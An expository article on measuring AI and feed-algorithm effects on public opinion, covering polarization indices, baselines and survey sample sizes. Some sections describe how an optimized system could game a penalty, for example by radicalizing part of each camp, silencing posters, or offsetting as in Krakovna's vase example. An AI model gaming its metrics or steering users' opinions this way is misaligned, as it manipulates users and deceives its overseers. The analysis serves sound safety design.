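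The bimodality coefficient doesn't depend on how far apart the peaks are. It is 1 for every population with exactly two positions, including one with 99% of people at 3 and 1% at 4. As a result, when simulated people in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours', variance-based measures fall but the coefficient settles above zero. A penalty on it could therefore continue after people had practically agreed. Di Martino and colleagues also found that the coefficient often indicates strong bimodality in lopsided distributions with a single peak, which is a serious fault when one camp is much larger than the other.

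Van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement, another measure they tested, does depend on distance. It runs from −1, with half the population at each end, to 1, with everyone in one category. Applying its formula gives 0 for A and 0.17 for B, so by this measure there is more agreement in B, which is split into two camps, than in A, which is evenly spread.

### The Esteban–Ray index

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed their index in 1994 to capture societies that divide into large, distant groups:

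ER = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) pⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The distance |yᵢ − yⱼ| represents the alienation one group feels from another. The exponent α gives extra weight to large groups, on the theory that people feel more antagonism when many others share their position. With α = 1, each term for A is 0.2³ times a distance, and the distances sum to 40, so the index is 0.32. B has two terms of 0.5³ × 2, so its index is 0.50.

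With α = 0, the index is the average distance between two people chosen at random, and it falls from 1.6 to 1.0. The ranking of A and B reverses at an α of about 0.51, so a developer who picks 0.4 and one who picks 0.6 would train their systems in opposite directions. Esteban and Ray's axioms permit any α above 0 up to about 1.6.

*A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* (Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima, 2021) builds an index from the judgments of 58 experts because measures of dispersion neglect bimodality. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) compares several indices with the experts' ranking of 15 hypothetical distributions, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Esteban–Ray scored 0.89 with an exponent of 0.8, but only 0.52 with an exponent of 1.6. These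 results favour an exponent near 0.8 if the index should match what researchers mean by polarization, but they don't show which distributions do harm.

For a five-point scale, *A Polarized Discourse* gives the expert-weighted index as a formula over pairs of people:

P = 1.07 × %(2,4) + 1.35 × %(1,4 or 2,5) + 1.98 × %(1,5)

Each percentage is the share of all pairs who hold those two positions. The index rises from 46.0 for A to 53.5 for B. Pairs on the same side contribute nothing, so, as Aranda and colleagues point out, the index is zero even when 10% of people are at 3, 40% at 4 and 50% at 5.

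The number of answer options affects any Esteban–Ray score. If each of B's camps spread over ten almost identical positions on a finer scale, the index with an exponent of 1 would drop from 0.50 to about 0.05, because each group would be a tenth of the size. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, developed a version for continuous distributions. The shape of the distance term is also disputed. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, argue that the original proof depends on treating individuals as infinitely divisible. Without that assumption, the same axioms permit other functions of distance, some of which rank societies more intuitively. They also show which axiom to drop if antagonism stops growing beyond a certain distance.

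### Gaps between parties and in feelings

The gap between party means is |m_D − m_R|, where Hewitt and colleagues take m_D and m_R to be the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans. It can't be calculated from A or B alone, because it depends on which party's members hold each position. If all the Democrats in B are at 2 and all the Republicans at 4, the gap is 2. If each party splits evenly between 2 and 4, the gap is 0.

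For two equally large parties, the total variance equals the average variance within the parties plus (gap/2)², where the gap is the difference between the party means. The variance can therefore rise while the gap stays the same, as roughly happened after Hewitt and colleagues' chatbot conversations. The gap also excludes people without a party, and it can change even if nobody's opinion does. For example, if equal numbers of Republicans are at 3, 4 and 5, and those at 3 stop calling themselves Republicans, the party's mean rises from 4 to 4.5.

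Affective polarization is about feelings rather than policy. Surveys often measure feelings with a thermometer from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and the index is the average of:

warmth toward one's own side − warmth toward the other side

Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 scores 50, the difference between the two ratings. If both ratings fall by 10, the score is still 50, even though hostility toward the other party has grown. A developer who is worried about hostility should therefore track the rating of the other party separately. An index of policy opinions can't replace this index, because people can come to despise each other without changing their minds about any policy.

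### Counting positions

Diversity indices start from how many positions people hold. Shannon entropy is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is 1.61 for A and 0.69 for B. Taking exp(H) gives the effective number of positions, 5 and 2. This is the Hill–Shannon measure that Wright and colleagues applied to chatbots' claims, and it belongs to a family called Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much rare positions count. At q = 1, the formula is undefined, and exp(H) replaces it. If 96% of people are at 3 and 1% at each other point, D₀ is 5, because it counts every occupied position equally, while D₁ is 1.25 and D₂ is 1.08. Low orders suit a developer who wants to protect small minorities, although D₀ doesn't change until a minority position has no holders left.

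Hill numbers ignore how different the positions are. Half the population at 2 and half at 3 has the same score as half at each extreme. Ecologists face the same problem with closely related species, and they correct for it by including a similarity sᵢⱼ, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical:

D_s = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ

This helps most with unordered categories. Suppose half the population opposes a basic income, a quarter wants $1,000 a month and a quarter wants $1,050. The Hill number of order 2 is 2.67, as if there were nearly three positions. If the two amounts have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and each has a similarity of 0 to opposition, D_s is 2.03.

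On an opinion scale, D_s behaves much like a measure of spread. In the table, the similarity between two opinions is 1 minus a quarter of the distance between them. The table also adds population C, with half the people at 1 and half at 5.

| Index | A: 20% at each point | B: half at 2, half at 4 | C: half at 1, half at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |
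| Esteban–Ray, exponent 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Expert-weighted index | 46.0 | 53.5 | 99.0 |
| Effective number of positions | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Similarity-adjusted diversity | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Population C is the most diverse of the three by the similarity-adjusted index, so a developer who used the index to protect variety would reward a complete split between extremes.

The choice of index matters because training favours whatever lowers the penalty, so it can push a population into the cases where the indices disagree. The choice may seem to matter less on ordinary data. In the three studies of *A Polarized Discourse*, which asked people to estimate how opinion was distributed, the expert-weighted index had a correlation of about 0.88 with the standard deviation.

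### When answers to different questions line up

All of these indices can stay constant on every question while a population loses much of its variety. Suppose a population is split evenly between support and opposition on both gun control and a carbon tax.

| | Supports carbon tax | Opposes carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Supports gun control | 25%, later 50% | 25%, later 0% |
| Opposes gun control | 25%, later 0% | 25%, later 50% |

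The correlation between people's views on guns and their views on carbon rises from 0 to 1. Each question still divides people 50 to 50, so every index of a single question stays the same, and so does any sum of those indices. But the effective number of combinations of views falls from 4 to 2. With ten such questions, it could fall from 1,024 to 2.

Cultural diversity consists largely of unusual combinations of views and habits. A country with religious environmentalists and gun-owning socialists is more diverse than one where people have one of two standard sets. Unusual combinations also give people on opposite sides of one issue a reason to cooperate on another. Chatbots that adapt their answers to a user's political label could push people towards the standard sets.

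There is some evidence of this pattern in the United States from before people used chatbots. Lee and Sobel cite several studies that found little or no growth in the spread or bimodality of opinion over periods between the 1950s and 2012. The studies they cite on correlation have mixed results for the years up to 2004, but one found that answers to different questions became more correlated between 2004 and 2016. Di Martino and colleagues report Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative opinions rose from 10% in 1994 to 21% in 2014.

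To detect this, the developer has to ask the same people several questions, because separate polls on each issue can't show it. Ten yes-or-no questions have too many combinations of answers to count reliably in a sample of a few thousand, but only 45 pairs, so the average absolute correlation between pairs is a practical index. Another option is the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions on which people differ. *SimPol* applies it to its estimates of how opinions depend on one another. For the two questions above, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.

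Correlations between pairs of questions can still miss how opinions are related. For example, people might split evenly on each of two issues, with unrelated views on the two, and support a third policy exactly when their first two answers differ. No pair of questions would then be correlated, even though only four of the eight possible combinations of answers would occur.

### Satisfying the index and defeating its purpose

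Suppose a system has already turned A into B, and the developer penalizes it because the variance is below 2. Undoing the change would mean moving 60% of the population by one point, with 20% returning to the middle and 40% going out to the ends. But the system can also restore the variance to 2 by moving a third of each camp one point outward, from 2 to 1 or from 4 to 5. That takes little more than half as much movement, so a per-user penalty would favour it too. The middle would still be empty, and a third of the population would have become more extreme.

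Indices that give extra weight to large groups have the opposite weakness, because they can fall when a group breaks up, even though its members have moved apart. In an example from Aranda and colleagues, half the population is in the middle of the scale and a quarter is at each end. Then a tenth of the population moves from the middle toward one end by a tenth of the scale's length, and another tenth moves the same distance toward the other end. This lowers the Esteban–Ray index with an exponent of 0.8 from about 0.53 to 0.44.

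Aranda and colleagues' index measures the least effort needed to bring everyone to one position, with extra weight for large groups and long moves. It avoids that problem but has a related one, because it can fall when people move to an extreme. In one example, they place 40 people at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and square both the group sizes and the distances. When one of the 60 moves to 1, the index falls from 276.9 to 274.2, and it stays below its starting value until about 17 have moved. Under a penalty on this version of the index, a system could radicalize more than a quarter of the larger group and still receive a lower penalty than if it had moved no one.

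The gap between parties is open to similar abuse. If the Democrats are at 2 and the Republicans at 4, moving a quarter of the Democrats to 5 and a quarter of the Republicans to 1 cuts the gap from 2 to 0.5 but raises the variance from 1 to 1.75.

When an index is computed from posts instead of survey answers, a system may be able to change it without changing any opinions. *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) models people who choose whether to speak and how heatedly. As the rhetoric grows more intense, moderates fall silent, and the population looks more polarized although nobody has changed their mind. If everyone at 3 in population A stopped posting, along with half of those at 2 and 4, the variance among the remaining posters would be 3 instead of 2. A recommender penalized for that variance could lower the penalty by discouraging people with extreme views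 from posting, without changing their views.

Hewitt and colleagues are wary of this kind of problem in their own work. They say developers shouldn't train models to match the results of deliberative polls, because a model could produce the same opinion shifts through a very different process.

### Using several indices

Penalizing several indices at once helps. After a third of each camp has moved outward, the variance has returned to its value in A, but the other two indices still indicate a problem: the effective number of positions is 3.8 instead of 5, and the Esteban–Ray index with an exponent of 1 is 0.41 instead of 0.32. However, all three indices have improved compared with B, so training would reward the outward move. Whether the system then refilled the middle would depend on the penalty weights and on how much engagement it would lose by doing so.

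Those weights matter even more when the indices conflict. If the developer wants less polarization and more variety, the change from A to B improves one index and worsens the other, so the weights alone determine whether the system should make it. A developer can avoid choosing weights by setting a limit on each index, but this rules out some changes that most people would welcome.

Enough indices together determine the whole distribution. On a five-point scale, four independent numbers are enough, because the five shares must add up to 100%. A penalty on all four would leave no room for gaming that question, or for people to change their minds about it for good reasons. It would still miss correlations between questions, the parties people belong to and how they feel about each other.

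A developer can also keep some indices out of the objective and use them only as checks. This works as long as the checks don't influence which version of the system the developer keeps. If the developer retrains the system until a version passes, the checks become part of the optimization, though a weaker part than the penalty. Somebody should therefore also look at the opinion distributions themselves.

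### Matching the index to the harm

The table pairs some possible harms with an index for the penalty and a second measure to watch.

| Feared harm | Index to penalize | What it can miss | Measure to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drifts towards one view | Fall in variance | An empty middle, or a few people becoming extreme | Effective number of positions |
| Two large, distant camps form | Rise in Esteban–Ray, exponent near 0.8 | Groups that fragment as they move apart | Variance |
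| Parties move apart on policy | Rise in the gap between party means | Division within parties, changes in membership | Variance within each party |
| Party supporters grow hostile | Rise in affective polarization | Both ratings falling together | Warmth toward the other side |
| Rare views or traditions disappear | Fall in a Hill number of low order | Near-duplicates that count as variety | Similarity-adjusted diversity |
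| Opinions merge into standard packages | Rise in average correlation between questions | Patterns among three or more questions | Effective number of combinations |

To choose among them, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the feared harm as a pair of distributions, one before and one after. Do the same for a change that should be allowed.
2. Pick an index from the table, and fix its exponent, the number of answer options and the direction of change that incurs the penalty.
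3. Calculate the index for both pairs, and reject it if it penalizes the allowed change or passes the harmful one.
4. In a simulation, search for the cheapest way to lower the penalty, and inspect the distribution that results.
5. Repeat the search with the second measure included, and keep that measure out of training if it can serve as an independent check.

For example, a developer who fears hostile camps might choose the change from A to B as the harm and an equal shift by everyone as the change to allow. Variance fails at step 3 because it falls from A to B. Esteban–Ray with an exponent of 0.8 passes because it rises from 0.44 to 0.57 and does not change under the equal shift. The search at step 4 should then find the trick of splitting the central group, which lowers Esteban–Ray but slightly raises the variance. The developer could also penalize rises in variance, but would then need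 a new second measure and another search.

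## Choosing a baseline when almost everyone uses AI

To turn an index into a penalty, a developer must compare it with a baseline, and some baselines hide real effects. When researchers switched on the social network X's feed algorithm for one group of users, those users' political views moved 0.12 SDs in a conservative direction, but switching it off for another group hardly changed their views. A developer who ran only the switch-off test would have found nothing to penalize. The problem is worse for AI assistants, because AI has already had a chance to influence almost everyone's opinions.

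### Six possible baselines

| Baseline | What it penalizes | What it excuses | Can a developer estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions at launch | All change since launch, whatever the cause | Any influence from before launch | Yes, but only from a survey at the time |
| Opinions under a random recommender | Effects of choosing items for each user | Effects of the catalogue itself | Yes for a feed, but it's hard to define for a chatbot |
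| Opinions if the system did nothing from now on | New effects, and old ones that would fade | Old effects that last | Yes, with a switch-off test |
| Opinions if this system had never existed | Effects beyond those of the products people would have used instead | Effects that all the products share | Sometimes, with a comparison group from launch onwards |
| Opinions without any AI | Effects of the whole industry | Influences other than AI | Hardly, once most people use AI |
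| Opinions after deliberation | Departures from where informed discussion leads | Agreement that informed discussion would also produce | Only for questions that a deliberative poll has covered |

Opinions at launch are a flawed baseline because the world keeps changing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square. But the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. A system with last year's opinions as its baseline has the same incentive to undo the earthquake's effect on the debate about building codes. This baseline also counts the arrival of new users as opinion change. If early users average 7 on some question and an equal number of later users average 5,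 the platform's average falls from 7 to 6 although nobody has changed their mind.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted solves the sushi problem, since the customer eats the sushi in both worlds. But it creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Their agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the world without the agent the vase breaks, so every moment it stays intact adds to the penalty. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts it back. An assistant that earned a reward for explaining the evidence on vaccines would have a similar incentive to talk the user out of believing that evidence afterwards.

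Their remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, so that the agent is penalized for each effect once, when it acts. This misses delayed effects unless the designer also simulates what would happen later. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. A feed has delayed effects too. A suggestion to follow a political activist may not change the user's mind that day but may fill their feed with the activist's posts for months.

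A random recommender avoids both incentives because the system's own behaviour doesn't change this baseline. Carroll and colleagues chose it as a practical stand-in for a user who knows about all the available content and fully controls how their preferences develop, an ideal nobody can observe. Random recommendations still reflect any imbalance in the catalogue. If 70% of the posts on a platform favour one side, about 70% of random recommendations will too. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, since random answers would be useless.

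### Estimating a population's missing opinions

Nobody can observe the same user both with and without a system, which is a more serious problem for a per-user penalty than for a population penalty. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that their per-user method relies on. The designer has to add assumptions, for example by building them into a simulator.

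The only baseline a population penalty requires is the distribution of opinion in a comparable group, so nobody has to guess what each user would otherwise have thought. In the earlier example of five people on a scale, the inward move and the crossing ended in the same distribution, so comparing randomly assigned groups could not distinguish them, however many people took part. This doesn't affect the population penalty, which is the same in both cases.

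### The X feed experiment

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared two baselines. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The survey company YouGov recruited active users in the United States, and 4,965 completed the study. About three quarters were already using the algorithmic feed. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

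Among the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, the difference between those who switched and those who stayed is the effect of turning the algorithm on. Among the other 3,759, the same comparison gives the effect of turning it off. The table shows both effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, positive numbers mean a conservative shift.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
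|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| View that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

The four shifts in attitudes after switching on were statistically significant, but the effects of switching off were not. For the effect of switching off on the combined index of attitudes, the published p-value of 0.453 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 SDs either way, so the study would have detected a reversal of 0.12 SDs.

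The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations, and it led some of them to follow conservative activists. This influenced their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who hadn't.

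That explanation may be incomplete, because people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college-educated than those who hadn't. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

The sample was too small to test differences by party reliably, but the effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. If so, the algorithm probably widened the gap between the parties on these issues without making their supporters like each other less. A penalty on affective polarization would have been zero.

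Costa asks in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* what a few years could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. We can't tell from the experiment, because the effect might accumulate, or it might level off once users have found the accounts they like.

### Why the Meta studies found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran three experiments that greatly changed people's feeds and found no effect on their political attitudes. One switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Another experiment removed reshared posts for three months from the feeds of some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook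 users in the study. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023) reports that this greatly reduced the political news those users saw but changed neither polarization nor individual attitudes.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe the third experiment, with 23,377 users, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, Facebook showed the treatment group fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics by ranking those posts lower. They made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources rather than from the other side, and people engaged more often with the like-minded posts that remained. The experiment had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

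These studies are good evidence that adjusting an established feed for a few months doesn't undo polarization. They are weaker evidence about what the feeds had done before, since every participant was already a user. Suppose an algorithm has shifted its users by e, and a fraction s of that shift survives for the length of a switch-off test. Then the test finds:

measured effect = (1 − s) × e

If e is 0.12 SDs and 90% of it survives, the measured effect is 0.012, too small for even the X experiment to detect. Experiments that make people stop using a platform also cut them off from the accounts they follow, so less of the shift should survive. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving it during the 2020 election reduced participants' reported net votes for Trump, though this effect didn't meet the significance threshold the researchers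 set in advance.

Another limitation is that Nyhan and colleagues could only rule out effects of 0.12 SDs or more on each measure. In the earlier example of a million users, a shift of 0.1 SDs moved 40,000 people across the midpoint, so an effect too small for this study to rule out could still decide a close vote.

For AI assistants, s is uncertain. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15% of the effect of one persuasive conversation remained after five to ten months. If effects usually fade like that, a switch-off test lasting five to ten months would recover most of them, but a two-week test might miss a lot. Effects that change where people get their information, as on X, will probably last longer.

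### When the comparison group also uses AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. That doesn't count people who only use a rival's assistant or read AI summaries in search results. In countries where AI is common, the people who still avoid it are unlikely to be a fair comparison. On X, even something as minor as a feed setting went with differences in age and education. Refusing AI altogether probably goes with larger differences, including in politics.

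Paying a random sample of users to give up their assistant would avoid relying on people who chose to abstain. But many of them would switch to another company's assistant, which may well have learned from similar data and may influence them in much the same way. Hewitt and colleagues compared the effects of six models on 12 topics and found a difference on only one, US emissions targets, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

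Suppose three companies each serve a third of a population, and each company's assistant has moved its users' opinions up by 0.1 SDs. AI as a whole has then moved average opinion by 0.1 SDs. If one company closed and 90% of its users went to the other two, the population's average would fall by only a third of 10% of 0.1, or about 0.003 SDs. Each company could honestly report an effect of 0.003 SDs from an experiment, yet the three estimates would add up to only a tenth of the actual shift.

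The 0.003 measures how much would change if this company withdrew its product, which helps in judging whether withdrawal would do any good. A regulator or a historian is interested in the 0.1, which measures how far AI has moved the population. A developer that bases its penalty on the smaller figure will have almost no incentive to change an influence that the whole industry shares.

One way to divide the larger figure is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds across every possible order of arrival. If users always switch to a remaining company, the first company to arrive causes the entire 0.1 and the others add nothing. Each company is first in a third of the orders, so each is responsible for 0.033. The three shares now add up to the full effect, but calculating them requires an estimate of what people would think without any AI.

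### Designs that can still work

**Launching region by region.** If a company releases a product in some regions before others, the regions still waiting can serve as a baseline for what would have happened without it. Suppose the SD of opinion falls from 2.0 to 1.8 where the product is available and from 2.0 to 1.9 where it isn't. The estimated effect is −0.1, provided that the two sets of regions would otherwise have changed in parallel. Facebook opened to US colleges one after another from 2004, and economists later used this rollout to study its effect on students' mental health. The method captures influence between neighbours in the same region, but the comparison ends when the last region gets the product. It is too late to use this method for chat assistants in general, but it can still be used for new features.

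A **long-term holdout** is a random group that doesn't get the product, or keeps an older version of it, from the day of launch. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a small random group on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues cite research on that launch which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content, although the research measured what people saw, not what they came to believe. A holdout from the first day detects lasting effects that a switch-off test misses. However, the company loses some engagement, and friends who have the product can still influence people in the holdout. A holdout for an AI assistant must also be large enough to allow for the many people in it who will use a rival.

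**Outages and bans.** An outage that affects only some users comes close to random assignment, but it usually lasts hours, which is too short for most people's political opinions to revert. Bans last longer. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Comparing Italians' opinions with those of their neighbours over that month would still test the effect of switching AI off, and Italian news and users who got around the block would complicate the results. A ban that starts before a product becomes popular is more informative because it prevents the first exposure, but countries that ban products early also tend to have different politics and media from other countries.

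A company can give different versions of its model to random groups of users and compare the groups' opinions, much as Hewitt and colleagues did with six companies' models. This costs little and can continue indefinitely. It measures only differences between versions, which is enough for deciding which one to release but won't reveal a slant they all share. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization when they compared X's two standard feeds, but they cite an independent experiment on X in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed did change it. Comparing successive versions can also reveal slow drift if the company keeps the oldest version running for one of the groups.

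**Synthetic populations.** The developer can also construct a comparison group, for example by combining several regions without the product and weighting them so that together they match the region that has it on earlier opinions and demographics. The reweighting in the X experiment was a simple version of this. This method adjusts only for measured characteristics, and it requires regions without the product.

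A baseline could also come from simulated people. Carroll and colleagues' model of how preferences change can simulate a population under a random recommender, but its training data come from people who were already using recommenders. When they tested the model on policies it hadn't seen, they could check its predictions against the true simulated users. A company would have no such check. Simulating people using only writing from before 2022 would avoid contamination by chatbots, but the simulations would not reflect events since then.

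An established company's best option is probably to withhold each major new feature from a random group for a year or more and to keep an old model running for another group. This would measure the effect of what the company adds from now on, but neither this nor any later experiment can recover the effect of the years before the groups existed.

### Deliberation as the standard

All the baselines so far describe what people would think under other conditions, whether or not those conditions are better. A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is meant to show what people would think after hearing good arguments. A random sample of the public reads briefings, talks in small groups, and questions competing experts.

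Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for judging AI against the results of deliberation. People who disagree about where opinion should go may still agree that deliberation is a fair way for it to change. Participants learn facts and hear objections they would otherwise have missed. If they change their minds, they do so mainly for reasons they accept. A deliberative baseline also answers the objection that a population penalty punishes justified agreement. If discussing the engineering evidence leads a representative sample to agree on building codes, an assistant that does the same for its users has moved them towards the baseline.

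Hewitt and colleagues themselves raise many of the objections to this method. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefings, and nobody can do this from a neutral position. The ideal behind the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the polls they used took place in the United States. Results also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They recommend investigating large differences case by case, since an assistant could be right where the deliberators were wrong, and being especially suspicious when a difference benefits the company that makes the model.

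The outcome may also depend on who is in the group. In the earlier experiment with groups of three, discussion made people more extreme when nobody in the group disagreed. Representative samples reduce this risk but don't remove it, because small groups still vary. Sampling error is also large relative to the average fall in the four US polls, which was 0.13. Each poll had between 393 and 962 participants, and with 500 people and a true SD of 3 points, an estimate of the SD is typically off by about 0.09.

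A deeper objection is that a deliberative baseline gives the system a target to move people toward. Under the other baselines, the system minimizes its penalty by leaving opinion where it would have been. With a deliberative baseline, it reduces the penalty by bringing millions of people to the conclusions of a few hundred, even if those millions do none of the reasoning. The conclusions were legitimate because of the deliberation that produced them, and a penalty on the distribution of opinion doesn't measure whether people deliberated.

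A developer can keep much of the benefit by using the poll to set a penalty-free range rather than a target. Suppose a holdout group averages 5.0 on some proposal and a deliberative poll ends at 5.6. Any user average between the two would incur no penalty, and outside that range the penalty would grow with the distance. An average of 5.3 would incur no penalty, while 5.9 would incur a penalty for 0.3 points and 4.8 for 0.2. Within the range, the system gains nothing by pushing people further, and it incurs no penalty for informative answers that happen to move them towards the poll's result. The same rule could apply to the SD. This approach would work only for the few questions that have a recent poll. For the rest, the developer would have to rely on the holdout group alone.

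## Measuring opinion change across a platform

To detect a shift of 0.05 SDs in average opinion, a developer has to survey about 6,300 people in each of two groups, one with the system and one without it. That is a tiny fraction of a large platform's users. The same shift in a single user is undetectable, because a person's answers to the same question vary far more than that from day to day.

### A survey in five steps

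The choice of baseline decides who belongs in the comparison group, for example a long-term holdout. After that, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the questions, the index and the smallest change that matters before looking at any data.
2. Assign users to the two arms at random and invite a random sample from each.
3. Ask both samples the same questions in the same weeks, and ask at least some people twice.
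4. Compare the arms with each other, not this year's answers with last year's.
5. Test the change in the mean and the change in the SD separately.

The first step guards against false alarms. Running two tests on each of 20 questions gives 40 tests, and about two of these will look significant at the 5% level even if the system has no effect. A developer who picks questions after seeing the results could report those two, or leave out two real effects. Requiring stronger evidence from each test, by dividing the 5% threshold by 40, roughly doubles the number of people needed.

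The samples should include people who had access to the system but hardly used it. Leaving them out would undo the random assignment, because heavy users differ from light ones. If half the people given access use the system and their opinions shift by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, while the other half's don't change, the average shift for the whole group is 0.05. A penalty on the whole population should use that figure.

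The last step separates a shared shift from a pull towards the mean, but the two can be hard to tell apart on a bounded scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, people at 10 can't move up, so a general upward shift also bunches responses near the top and narrows their spread.

### How many people to ask

By convention, a survey should have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of people per arm is:

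for the mean: n = 2(1.96 + 0.842)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

for the SD: n = (1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln r)² ≈ 7.85 / (ln r)²

Here δ is the shift in the mean, measured in SDs, and r is the SD in one arm divided by the SD in the other. The values 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for the 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Change to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.1 SDs | 1,600 |
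| Mean shifts by 0.05 SDs | 6,300 |
| Mean shifts by 0.01 SDs | 157,000 |
| SD falls by 5% | 3,000 |
| SD falls by 1% | 78,000 |

If 30% of people respond, getting 6,300 completed answers in each arm requires 21,000 invitations per arm. The developer also has to check that the same kinds of people respond in both arms.

The formula for the SD assumes normally distributed opinions. In general, the required sample size is proportional to the kurtosis minus 1. An even spread of opinion requires 40% as many people as a normal distribution, while a population with a kurtosis of 5, where most people are near the middle and a few are far from it, requires twice as many.

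Few published experiments could have detected a modest narrowing of opinion. In Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed. If the two arms were equal in size, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a fall of about 11% or more in the standard deviation of opinions.

A developer who penalizes the Wasserstein distance will partly penalize chance differences, because two samples never match exactly and the distance between them is above zero even when the populations are identical. With 6,300 people per arm and normally distributed data, the distance averages about 0.023 SDs by chance, nearly half the distance for a real shift of 0.05 SDs. The developer can find this chance level for any dataset by shuffling people between the arms many times and recalculating the distance each time.

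### Inconsistent answers

Suppose true opinions have an SD of 1 and each answer contains a random error with an SD of 0.5. Two answers by the same person would then have a correlation of 0.8 and would typically differ by about 0.7, fourteen times the 0.05 shift the developer wants to detect. To detect a shift that small in one user, the developer would need about 1,570 answers from that person before the change and as many after it.

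Survey errors distort a per-user penalty on squared movement much more than they distort an average. Suppose the developer surveys everyone before and after, and only the users of the system have moved, all by 0.05. The average squared difference would be 0.5 in the comparison arm and 0.5025 among the system's users. Detecting that gap would take about 1.3 million people per arm. If the developer averages the signed differences instead, most of the errors cancel, and about 3,100 people per arm are enough.

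Errors don't cancel in a measure of spread, because they add to the variance:

observed variance = true variance + error variance

The table shows how this hides a 5% fall in the true SD.

| Error variance, if true variance starts at 1 | Observed fall in SD | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 3,000 |
| 0.25 | 4.0% | 4,800 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 12,600 |

Errors can also produce a false alarm. If talking to an assistant helps people work out what they think, they may answer more consistently afterwards. If the error variance fell from 0.25 to 0.15 while the spread of opinion stayed the same, the observed variance would fall by 0.1, about as much as if the true SD had fallen by 5%.

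Asking the same people twice solves both problems. If the errors in the two answers are unrelated, the covariance between the answers equals the true variance. In the example, the covariance would be 1 in the comparison arm and 0.9025 in the other, regardless of how the errors affected each arm's observed variance. With an error variance of 0.25, detecting this difference takes about 3,900 people per arm. The interval between the two surveys should be long enough for people to forget their first answers but too short for many of them to change their minds. People who misread a question the same way twice will still inflate the estimate.

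### What a randomized AI conversation identifies

Even a precise estimate of the difference between the arms may not answer the developer's question. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist assigned to the uncivil chatbot calms the exchange, while an internet troll assigned to the same chatbot insults it back and the exchange escalates. Each person's traits helped shape the conversation, and those traits may also affect the opinions the researcher measures afterwards.

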